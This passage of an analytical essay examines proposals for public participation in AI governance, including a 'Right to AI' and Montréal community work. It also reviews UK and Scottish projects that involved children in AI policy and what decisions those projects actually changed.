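Mushkani and colleagues want to replace this dependence on companies' goodwill with a "Right to AI". They call it a power right, to distinguish it from more familiar rights to information or redress. A right to explanation would let a rejected loan applicant learn why the bank's software rejected her application. The Right to AI would give her and others a collective say in what the software is for, what data it uses and how much risk is acceptable.

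Their main argument is democratic, and close to Aitken's normative reason for engagement. They add that large datasets may miss the values of minorities, that a few companies controlling AI could narrow what people come to believe, and that the public produces the data. They also describe four levels of participation. At the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. Private companies lead participation at the second level, and governments lead it at the third. At the highest, citizens control AI through bodies such as assemblies and cooperatives that own training data.

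Mushkani and colleagues' practical recommendations are milder than the word "right" suggests. Local AI councils would start as advisers and might gain authority over time, and the question of funding is left to future research. Aitken's work on wind farms also gives reason for caution, because objectors there already had a formal opportunity to take part and gained little from it except delay.

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) makes the proposal more practical by confining it to cities and their public spaces. Residents would be entitled to notice of a system, power in decisions about it, documents they can understand, ways to challenge it, data practices that don't exploit them, and representation of their differing views. Cities could support these entitlements with clauses in supplier contracts on audits and on when to review or retire a system. This gives the right some force,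 because a company that wants the city's business has to accept the terms, but a city can't impose terms this way on a chatbot that its residents use at home.

Mushkani's research in Montréal also includes a case where participants had a traceable effect, though on a model rather than a public decision. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped build a set of 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces. The comparisons used six criteria drawn from 634 concepts that the communities had defined. Mushkani then used the comparisons to adjust an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. At a workshop, residents favoured the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100.

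The participants had a modest influence on what the model produced. But comparing images involves less discussion and reasoning than deliberation, and the images didn't change anyone's surroundings. It would be stronger evidence for public participation if a council changed its plans for a street, or cancelled a contract for an AI system, because of what residents had concluded.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

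An election gives every voter an equal say, while a forum gives a lot of attention to the few people willing to attend. Some supporters of strong state oversight want consistent rules for AI, and Mushkani and colleagues report that critics of local governance fear citizens' bodies would fragment regulation or amplify parochial biases. On this view, someone who dislikes how the government regulates AI should try to persuade voters.

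Aitken's own studies show how easily a sample becomes lopsided. Of the 23 people in the banking focus groups, 17 were women, and everyone in the Covid forums had volunteered. People with less money may be especially hard to reach. In a survey for the Scottish Government's *Attitudes to land reform*, 13% of respondents had taken part in decisions about land use. People in the most deprived areas were half as likely as others to have done so, but just as interested in taking part in future. This suggests that organisers shouldn't take low turnout in poor areas as a sign of indifference, although a survey about land can't show how many people want a say over AI.

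Aitken's reply, as with her Scottish focus groups, is that the banking study recruited for variety because she and her co-authors wanted to learn what conditions lay behind people's support or concern. That is a good answer when the aim is to discover problems, since even one atypical student can notice that a gambling blocker might stop someone getting a mortgage. But it doesn't justify using the same sample to settle a conflict of interests. If sharing more customer data would reduce fraud but expose some people to predatory lenders, 23 people in the north-east of England can't decide for everyone how to balance the two.

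One remedy is to seek out the people whom open invitations miss. The University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI* describes a project that worked with community-run organisations to involve people whom AI had harmed or whose voices were often underrepresented. Aitken was on the project team, along with researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, University College London and Oxford. A local organisation can reach people who would never answer a university's advertisement. It also has its own priorities and leaders, so researchers need to check that they are hearing from its members and not just the people who run it.

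The argument from elections is strongest against citizen control, the highest of Mushkani and colleagues' four levels, because an elected council could fairly ask what entitles an assembly of volunteers to overrule it. Aitken has supported a more modest role for the public. She, Elstub and their colleagues wanted forums to feed into the government's pandemic policymaking, which would leave ministers to decide.

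Ministers also learn very little about voters' views on AI from an election. A voter who chooses a party for its policies on tax and hospitals cannot use the same vote to express a view on credit scoring. A bank's managers are unelected and can make many decisions about AI that no law covers. A government's mandate does not help the people affected by those decisions until the government uses it.

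The public may have few other ways to be heard. At the Turing's fourth AI UK conference, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said she knew of no consultation process that allowed meaningful engagement on matters such as AI, according to Computer Weekly. James Scott, an adviser to the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, said engagement often came too late, after officials or developers had made the main decisions.

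In November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI to try to show what a better process might look like. Its members spent four days learning about AI. One of them, Margaret Colling, said she had never expected to form cohesive opinions on anything so technical. She thought the public could form opinions on any matter affecting their daily lives "if given the relevant information". This is encouraging, but whoever selects the information has a lot of power. The panel's members wanted more exercises like it. Computer Weekly does not report that their conclusions changed any decision.

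Even a well-chosen panel may not reach a single view for a government to follow. In one of Mushkani's studies, 28 Montréal residents rated and ranked images of streets, with small-group discussion in some sessions. Across that study and a smaller one, people agreed more about some easily visible features than about whether a street was inclusive. Structured discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not resolve other disagreements. Mushkani argues that a city should record such disagreements rather than average them away. Somebody then has to choose between the residents' views, and an elected council has a better claim to do that than the panel.

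## What her projects with children did and found

Unlike an adult, a ten-year-old who dislikes the government's policy on AI can't vote against it. Her parents can vote with her interests in mind and may know more than she does about what is dangerous, but they don't always know what she asks a chatbot.

Aitken treats children as a leading case because AI affects them heavily and they have very little say in it. Aitken and Briggs point to smart toys, software that filters what children see online, and services that children use but that weren't designed for them. Products made for children can fail them too. In 2018 the BBC tested two mental health chatbots and concluded that they did not deal properly with children's reports of sexual abuse. The Alan Turing Institute's 2025 briefing *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* goes further, saying that children may be the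 group most affected by generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) and are the least represented in decisions about it. The first part would be hard to prove, since AI also threatens adults' jobs, but the case for involving children doesn't depend on their being the most affected.

Aitken's remedy is child-centred AI, which means considering children's rights and involving children throughout the design and governance of AI. UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, drafted guidance on it with Finland's government in 2020. The draft set nine requirements, including safety, privacy, fairness and the inclusion of children. UNICEF invited Aitken's team at the Turing to test the draft, and the team interviewed 14 public sector organisations across the UK.

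The interviewees wanted more specific advice for each sector, didn't know which of many guidance documents to follow, and were unsure how to apply data protection law. They also said they wanted to involve children but didn't know the best way to do it. Few public bodies would tell researchers working with UNICEF that they weren't interested in children's views, so saying they wanted to involve children is weak evidence that they did. Their uncertainty about how to do it is more believable, because admitting it doesn't make them look good. One interviewee warned that an organisation could produce plenty of metrics to prove it had included children, even if the children never understood what was going on.

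### The Scottish project

Aitken then led a project that worked directly with children, according to the Scottish AI Alliance, which carries out Scotland's AI strategy. The alliance and the Turing partnered on it with Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's rights organisation, and the Turing paid for the first stage. *Exploring Children's Rights and AI*, a Children's Parliament report, says that 87 children aged 7 to 11 from four schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Shetland and Stirling took part.

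In September and October 2022, staff spent a day at each school introducing children's rights and the basics of AI. In one game, the children wrote rules for an imaginary AI cat flap. One ten-year-old thought the school bell was probably AI, and only 11 of the 78 children who had answered a survey beforehand were confident that they knew what AI was and what it did in their lives.

The adults then chose 13 "Investigators" from the four classes, looking for children who were keen on the subject and might benefit educationally or socially. The Investigators met online six times, for 90 minutes each, to discuss AI and pass on what their classmates thought. They gathered those views through five "Missions", packs of activities for the whole class:

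1. Mapping where the children came across AI in their communities.
2. Playing an online game about machine learning.
3. Designing a "playground predictor".
4. Discussing present uses of AI in communities, education, healthcare and entertainment.
5. Imagining a future in which AI helps to keep children healthy, happy and safe.

The playground predictor was an imaginary system that would work out what equipment a playground needed. The children collected data at their own schools and had to interpret it as an AI system would. A ten-year-old in Stirling realised that because older users outnumbered younger ones, the system would keep choosing what the older ones wanted, and the younger ones would have no way to object.

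Suppose, for example, that a playground has 60 older users and 40 younger ones, and the system orders a climbing frame that suits the older group. Fifteen of the younger children stop coming. The older group's share of users rises from 60% to about 71%, which strengthens the case for ordering another climbing frame, even though nobody has entered a false figure.

Other children suggested improvements. One advised the system to stay up to date by checking what had happened last year. That would help if the school had just taken in a lot of small children, but it would not break the loop, because last year's users were the children whom last year's equipment suited. Another child wanted to talk to many children of different ages, which is better because it could reach the ones who had stopped coming. A third wanted the system to predict whether children had disabilities and needed different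 equipment. This might be fairer, but the school would have to collect sensitive information, and other children in the project were worried about privacy.

The exercise supports Aitken's view that people can reason about AI without technical training. It is weaker evidence of what children would have raised unprompted, because adults designed the Mission to bring out problems of fairness. A few good remarks also don't show how many of the 87 followed the argument.

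In March 2023 the Investigators met in person for the first time, at a three-day residential, and appeared at the Scottish AI Summit in Glasgow, which more than 400 people attended. They ran a workshop on children's rights and presented the project's findings as a news broadcast.

Almost all the children thought they should help decide how people make and use AI. But when staff asked whether they had a say, or how they would like to have one, the children either mentioned the project they were in or were unsure. Like the public bodies in the UNICEF interviews, they had no clear idea of what meaningful participation in AI development would look like.

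The second stage gave a partial answer by introducing each class to people who were building or using AI. It involved 93 children, most of them from the first stage, and 12 Investigators, according to Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2024). The Stirling class met researchers from the NHS and the University of Glasgow who were planning an AI system to help diagnose seizures in infants. The researchers wanted to know how children felt about using videos of children to train it.

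One child asked what would happen if a new illness appeared that wasn't in the machine's data. Another pointed out that people might be ashamed of what was wrong with them. Most of the class thought researchers should ask children for consent. They also preferred avatars, or the moving skeletons that the software extracts from a video, to real footage. The timing was good because the researchers were still developing their plans.

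The Investigators turned the four classes' views into 12 calls to action, and some of them presented these to Scottish Government officials and others in June 2024. They wanted companies to ask children before training AI on their data, schools to teach children about AI, and AI to support teachers without replacing them.

Children's Parliament had planned a third stage to make children's involvement a normal part of AI policy and development. It found that schools lacked teaching materials, so it spent the stage mainly on six lessons for primary schools and an online course for adults who work with AI. These help create the critical public that Aitken wants. But in the consensus statement's terms they are awareness raising, so in this stage the project moved away from participation.

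### The generative AI study of 2025

The Turing also ran a separate study of children and generative AI, with funding from the LEGO Group, that consisted of surveys and school workshops. Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues (2025) report the surveys in full in *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children*, which Aitken did not co-author. The polling company YouGov surveyed 780 children aged 8 to 12 and their parents or carers in November 2024. The researchers surveyed 1,001 teachers through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. The LEGO Group gave feedback on the questions for children and parents.

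Of the children, 22% had used generative AI. The figure was 52% in private schools and 18% in state schools. Among parents, 82% were concerned that their children might see inappropriate material, but only 41% worried about cheating at school. Children with additional learning needs who used the technology differed considerably from other users:

| Children who used generative AI | With additional learning needs | Without |
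|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT | 78% | 53% |
| Sought advice on something personal | 39% | 16% |
| Chatted to it or used it for company | 37% | 22% |
| Used it to play with friends | 30% | 19% |

These large differences are between small groups, because only about 170 of the 780 children had used generative AI. Since 58% of all those users had used ChatGPT, the first row implies that roughly a fifth of the users, or about 35 children, had additional learning needs. The finding that some of these children turn to a chatbot for company deserves a larger study before anyone designs a product or policy around it.

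Parents answered their own questions first and then handed the survey to their child. Of the children who were most excited about generative AI, 93% had parents who felt positive about their child using it. Children may pick up their parents' attitudes, or they may have given answers they thought their parents would like.

In the study, 57% of the teachers who knew that students used generative AI for schoolwork reported that students were submitting its output as their own. That could be true if only two or three pupils in each class did it. Hashem and colleagues therefore go beyond the data when they write, in one of the study's headline findings, that according to teachers more than half of the students who use generative AI for schoolwork submit its output as their own.

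For the other part of the study, the Turing and Children's Parliament ran three days of workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11 at two Scottish state schools. The children explored tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E. Many were hearing about generative AI for the first time. They worried a good deal about its environmental cost and found it hard to tell what was real from what AI had made. Children of colour were often frustrated or upset that the tools didn't produce images that looked like them. The children tended to prefer arts and crafts for creative activities.

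The study's surveys and workshops produced different findings about experience with generative AI. In the surveys, people who had used it more were generally more positive about it, whereas a significant number of children in the workshops liked it less after trying it. The Alan Turing Institute puts such differences down to method, which is probably right. People who enjoy a tool keep using it, so a survey of regular users leaves out many who tried it and gave up. The workshops included children who might never have chosen to use it. But those children also spent three days discussing the risks, so the tools may not have been the only reason they changed their minds.

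The workshops therefore tell us more about why a child might dislike generative AI than about how many children do. A survey that did not compare ethnic groups could not have found the problem with the images. The preference for arts and crafts needs more caution, because the funder sells plastic bricks and would welcome that result. The finding may still be true, but another funder should pay for a repeat study.

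### The Children's AI Summit

On 4 February 2025, the Turing's Children and AI team and Queen Mary University of London held the Children's AI Summit. Around 150 children aged 8 to 18 from across the UK took part, according to *The Children’s AI Summit* (Smith, 2025). Queen Mary's *Queen Mary University host world’s first Children’s AI summit* (2025) gives the number as "over 100", and ProFuturo's *Children’s Voices in AI Development* gives it as over 200. The LEGO Group again supported the work, along with the accountancy firm EY and the organisation Elevate Great.

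The main product was a Children's Manifesto for the Future of AI. Children had submitted ideas beforehand, and participants helped to refine the text. ProFuturo lists the manifesto's ten demands to world leaders. The first is to listen to children. Others include new laws on ethical AI, clean energy to power it, more education about it, openness from companies about how they built their systems, and the removal of biased or racist content from training data. These are sensible priorities, but most government ministers could agree to them without changing anything. The Scottish calls to action, which came out of two years' work, are easier to check because anyone can find out whether a company asked children before using their data.

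DIGIT's *What Do Children Want for the Future of AI?* reports that Aitken presented the manifesto at the AI Action Summit in Paris the following week, alongside a young person who had attended the children's event. Her team also planned to screen a short film there. Queen Mary had promised that people in power would "directly hear" children's hopes and fears, but the Paris organisers had placed the children's summit and its manifesto in their programme of side events. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation sent eleven youth ambassadors to the children's summit. Its *5Rights joins global call to make AI safe for children* describes the participants' contributions as views they "would have liked to bring directly to leaders in Paris".

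In Paris, 5Rights also joined a new coalition for AI that benefits children. The coalition's principles on data protection and safety resemble parts of the manifesto, but this is not evidence that the manifesto influenced them. Another organisation, Everyone.AI, had called for the coalition to be formed, and children's charities had been making similar demands for years.

### What changed

Two principles of the 2019 consensus statement, identifiable change and continuity, are a test of these projects. It is fair to look for changed decisions in particular, because The Alan Turing Institute's *AI, Children’s Rights, & Wellbeing* (2023) lists meaningfully involving children in decision-making as one of the team's aims.

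The Scottish project is by far the best documented, mostly by its organisers in Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026). It seems to have been good for the children. Parents described growing confidence, and a teacher in Edinburgh wrote that the project had given her class a real sense of being heard. The organisers selected these comments, which don't measure how much the children learned. The biggest opportunities, such as speaking at a summit, went to the 25 of the 140 children who were Investigators. One child had suggested changing the Investigators every year to make it fair, and the second stage did have a new group.

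About 2,500 adults heard the children's views at 28 events. Several people at the Scottish AI Summit promised to involve children in their work, but they had just heard a moving speech by a ten-year-old, and such promises could easily be forgotten. The Glasgow researchers' accounts are better evidence because they describe what the researchers did next. Isla Birnie, a research manager at the university, had planned a children's group to advise on neuroscience research. After the workshop, she and her colleagues began setting up a joint group to advise research teams across the city's children's hospital. Edmond Ho, a computer scientist on the seizure project, planned more workshops with patients and families. He also wrote that the children's concerns had reinforced his team's "initial ideas" about keeping humans involved in the system, so on that point the children confirmed an existing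 plan.

The clearest effect on policy was in education. In August 2024 Children's Parliament joined a working group drafting a framework for teaching about AI in Scottish schools. The finished framework has children's rights as a founding principle. Judy Robertson, a University of Edinburgh professor who worked on the draft, confirmed that Children's Parliament had influenced it heavily. But she gave particular credit to Sandra Rabbow, an adult project officer who had campaigned for rights to be prominent. Children's Parliament has promoted children's rights since 1996 and would probably have argued for them anyway, so it is hard to say how much the children themselves contributed.

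Their wording is easier to trace in a second document, the Scottish Government's guidance for teachers on using AI. It includes the line that AI should "support not replace" human-centred teaching, which closely follows one of the calls to action. The guidance was in the final stages of publication when Children's Parliament wrote its report in early 2026. But the idea was hardly controversial. When Hashem and colleagues asked teachers about a range of their tasks, over 80% expected generative AI to support rather than replace them in each one.

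Progress on the other calls is harder to find. A Scottish Government official said that work to put AI in the curriculum "continues". Children's Parliament names no company that stopped collecting children's data or changed a commercial AI product because of the project. This is not very surprising, since the Scottish Government can rewrite advice to teachers but has much less control over an American technology company. There is even less evidence that the manifesto's demands have been met. The Alan Turing Institute lists it among the "impacts" of its public policy work, under a headline about children's hopes for better education on AI. Aitken took it to further events, including a festival talk that June, advertised in SXSW London's *How Do We Make The Future?* (2025).

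The Scottish project worked with the same four classes for two years and kept returning to difficult ideas, which is far more continuity than most consultations provide. But it had no successor. Children's Parliament admits that "sustained and embedded mechanisms eluded us", and blames adults' reluctance to commit to formal ways for children to influence policy and design. It wants a permanent body with long-term funding and an institution responsible for it. It also notes that every workshop took place in a mainstream school, which left out children taught at home or in special schools.

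Some work has continued in 2026. Digital Child, an Australian research centre, is trying to replicate the Scottish project with help from its project lead, Gregory Metcalfe. In Britain, a minister was asked in January how the government would include children's perspectives in its generative AI policy, and pointed to a forthcoming summit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The summit took place from 20 to 22 April, and Wilton Park's *Childhood in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the government's technology department and the children's charity NSPCC as partners. Asked the same question in May, the minister said children's perspectives were "central" to the government's approach and pointed to the summit again, according to Parallel Parliament.
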